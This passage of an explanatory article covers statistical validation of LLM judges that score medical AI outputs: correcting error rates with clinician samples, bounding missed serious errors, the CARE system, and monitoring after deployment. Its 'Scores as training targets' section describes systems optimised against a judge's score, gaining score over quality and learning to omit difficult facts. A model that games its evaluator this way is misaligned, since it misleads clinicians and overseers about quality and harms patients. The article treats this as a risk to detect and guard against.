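The judge adds little precision here. Suppose it flagged eight outputs in the sample, six of them correctly. The clinicians would then have found 14 errors in 200 outputs, so their ratings alone also give an error rate of 7%, with an interval of 3.5% to 10.5%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human ratings that would give an equally narrow interval without the judge. In this example it is about 246, so the judge's scores on 2,000 outputs are worth about 46 more clinician ratings. If the judge had flagged 7% of outputs, and had wrongly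 flagged only one output and missed only one error in the sample, the effective sample size would be about 790.

The correction works only if the sample is random, the developers did not use the sampled outputs to tune the judge, and they fixed the sample size in advance. Adding ratings until the result looks good makes the interval invalid. With as few as ten disagreements, the usual formula is rough, and a bootstrap is a sensible check.

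Clinicians can rate different proportions of the flagged and unflagged outputs. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that dividing the outputs into groups and choosing how many to rate in each can narrow the confidence interval considerably. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from errors among the 1,920 outputs that the judge passed, so the best division of 200 ratings is about 17 flagged outputs and 183 unflagged ones.

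Developers can also send clinicians more of the outputs that the model labels with low confidence. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), each item's chance of human review depends on the model's stated confidence, and the estimate adjusts for those chances. In large samples, the estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the model's labels or confidence are.

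### A correction that halved the rate

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a clinician-rated sample to measure how often AI systems make potentially harmful decisions. The systems worked through 300 cases, most of them real hospital admissions, one stage at a time with only the information available at that stage. An LLM judge rated the potential harm of each decision, including harm from omissions.

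This produced 1,289 complete runs, each containing one system's decisions on one case. For 300 of the runs, three people with clinical backgrounds independently rated every decision, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The researchers oversampled runs that the judge had rated harmful, then weighted each run by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a run with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

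The judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' weighted ratings. The kappa between the two was only 0.21, so the judge could not replace clinicians on individual decisions. It was still useful for choosing which runs clinicians should read.

After the correction, 55.2% of the runs at one hospital that ended in an acceptable diagnosis still included a potentially unsafe decision (interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling runs, but not from selecting raters. In a pilot, ten raters judged the same 50 decisions, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was low (kappa 0.16). Another panel might therefore have found a different rate, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a safety rate depends on whose standard it uses.

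### Ranking systems

The same correction works for comparing two systems. Suppose a judge scores systems A and B on 500 cases and puts A ahead by an average of 0.40 points. Clinicians rate both systems on 50 of those cases and put A ahead by 0.10, while the judge puts A ahead by 0.45 on the same 50. The judge therefore overstates A's lead by 0.35 points, and subtracting this from 0.40 gives a corrected lead of 0.05.

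If the difference between A's lead in the judge's scores and its lead in the clinicians' ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point across cases, the interval for the corrected lead is at least ±0.28 points. The evidence then does not show which system is better, although A looked clearly ahead on the judge's scores alone.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested corrected rankings on general questions with known answers. With human labels for 5% of the data, the rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.77 on difficult science questions and 0.79 on mathematics problems. The intervals were wide, with lower bounds of 0.45 and 0.49, so a small labelled sample may be enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but not to rank those in between.

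A ranking is stable if it stays the same when researchers resample the cases, use ratings from a second panel of clinicians or, for a composite score, vary the weights within a defensible range.

### Catching serious errors

Before a hospital lets a judge accept outputs on its own, it needs to know how often the judge misses serious errors.

Suppose a judge misses none of the n serious errors in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible miss rate, about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

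| Outputs with a serious error, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the judge misses one error out of 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Only outputs that contain a serious error count towards the sample size, n. If 2% of outputs contain one, clinicians would have to read about 15,000 outputs to find 300. At 10 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. A test on 300 ordinary outputs would include about six with a serious error, and a metric's catching all six would be compatible with it missing up to 39% of such outputs in future.

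Researchers can find errors faster by searching incident reports, corrections and complaints. They can also plant errors in good outputs, but the test should also include real errors. They should not use the judge itself to find errors, because they would then collect only errors it can detect.

The limit also applies only to the mix of errors in the test. If three of the 300 outputs contain a wrong dose and the judge catches all three, its miss rate for wrong doses could still be as high as 63%. A psychiatric clinic would therefore need many separate examples of understated suicide risk, ideally from different patients and chatbots.

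When clinicians check only the outputs that an automatic judge flags, the false alarm rate determines how much work they save. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain a serious error and the judge flags all 20. If it also flags 5% of the good outputs, clinicians have to check 69 outputs instead of 1,000. If it flags 40% of the good ones, they have to check 412.

### Limiting missed errors with CARE

A developer can also set a limit on missed errors first and then adjust the judge's threshold to meet it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical summaries. The system marks summary sentences that the patient's record may not support, and record sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. A clinician then reviews the marked sentences.

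For unsupported sentences, a judge gives each sentence in the summary a score for how well the record supports it. The program needs a set of documents with known errors to choose the threshold below which it flags a sentence. It picks the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while meeting this condition:

(documents with an unflagged error + 1) ÷ (all documents + 1) ≤ limit

With 100 documents and a limit of 15%, the program may leave errors unflagged in up to 14 documents. If new documents resemble these 100, the chance that the next one contains an unflagged error is at most 15%, averaged over the possible sets of 100.

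CARE limits, with 95% confidence, the average share of a document's omissions that it fails to show the clinician. This requires at least 19 documents, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%.

Both limits held on average in tests on five collections of documents, but the amount of review varied. CARE flagged 8% to 24% of the summaries' sentences as possibly unsupported. To meet the limit on omissions, it had to show clinicians 26% to 72% of the sentences in the source documents. A weak judge can also meet a limit, but only by flagging nearly everything. One small model flagged every summary sentence in the two collections researchers tested it on.

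The guarantee covers errors as GPT-5 labelled them, and clinicians may disagree with those labels. To check this, two clinicians annotated 46 documents, and CARE flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences they marked. On notes of patient visits, the average share of omissions it failed to show was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the limit. Bedi, Lin and colleagues point out that a hospital can set the thresholds with its own clinicians' labels instead.

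CARE is better suited to assisting clinicians than to replacing them. In a preliminary study, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. They either found or were shown 79% of omissions with CARE, compared with 50% without it, and the reviews took no longer.

### New hospitals, systems and judges

An automatic judge that passes validation at one hospital needs testing at another, with raters who did not write its rubric or tune its prompt. Croxford and colleagues list validation in other health systems as future work, and the Mayo Clinic study covered two sites of the same organisation. CARE's limits also became less reliable when the researchers applied its thresholds to a different kind of document without resetting them.

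Validation studies should report results separately for each site. If a judge catches 95 of 100 serious errors at one hospital and 10 of 20 at another, the combined rate of 88% is too low for the first hospital (95%) and much too high for the second (50%).

Changes to the judge are easier to check than changes to the system it evaluates. When the judge's model or prompt changes, developers can run the new version on outputs that clinicians have already rated. They should keep some of these outputs out of all tuning, or the judge will gradually overfit to the test. When the system that writes the records changes, old ratings are much less useful, because the new system may make different mistakes. Clinicians then have to rate some of its outputs.

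McKinney and colleagues recommend keeping the model version fixed during an evaluation and using a judge from a different model family than the system under test. They also describe three stages of evidence, in order: tests on past data, silent use alongside routine care, and randomised comparisons. During silent use, a judge could score new records while clinicians still make every decision. This would show how the judge performs on current patients' records without exposing those patients to its mistakes.

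After a hospital starts relying on the judge, clinicians should keep rating a random sample that includes outputs the judge accepted, because reviewing only flagged records would miss any type of error the judge cannot detect. If an update introduces a new type of error in 2% of records, a random sample of 50 records has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

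### Scores as training targets

A validated score can become unreliable once developers use it to train a system or to choose between its drafts. The system then produces more high-scoring outputs, including some whose high scores are mistaken.

Choosing outputs by a judge's score can raise the score more than the quality, even when the judge's errors are random. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the score and quality correlate at 0.71. If a chatbot writes ten drafts of each record and keeps the one with the highest score, the chosen drafts score about 2.2 points above average. Only about 1.1 points of that gain is better quality, and the rest is error.

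Under these assumptions, the share of the measured gain that is real equals the square of the judge's correlation with quality. At a correlation of 0.85, only 72% of the gain would be real. If the judge consistently misses some kind of error, training on its scores can do more damage than using them to choose between drafts. For example, when a judge rarely detects omissions, training may reward a system for leaving out difficult facts, because including them risks errors that lower its score.

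In the MedUPS study, Ben Shoham and colleagues trained on one language model judge's scores and measured progress with a separate yes-or-no judge. Using separate judges is better than using the same score for training and evaluation, but two language models can miss the same errors. The safest evidence is clinicians' ratings of the trained system's outputs on cases not used in training.

### Official guidance

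Existing guidance covers how to report an evaluation and how to supervise AI in general. TRIPOD-LLM, which Croxford and colleagues followed, is a reporting guideline for studies of language models in healthcare. McKinney and colleagues describe it as a checklist for different study designs and tasks that emphasises transparency and task-specific results. A complete checklist makes a study easier to assess, but does not show that the automatic judge passed its evaluation.

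*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* summarises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and international Good Machine Learning Practice principles, which emphasise testing the human and the AI as a team and maintaining safety throughout a product's life. It also covers Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including that people can disregard their outputs. Whether these rules apply to a particular LLM judge depends on its intended use and legal classification.

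McKinney and colleagues note that acceptable thresholds for many metrics are still being determined. A hospital that wants to use an automatic judge therefore has to choose its own limits for missed errors and false alarms, and its clinicians should agree on them before anyone sees the results.
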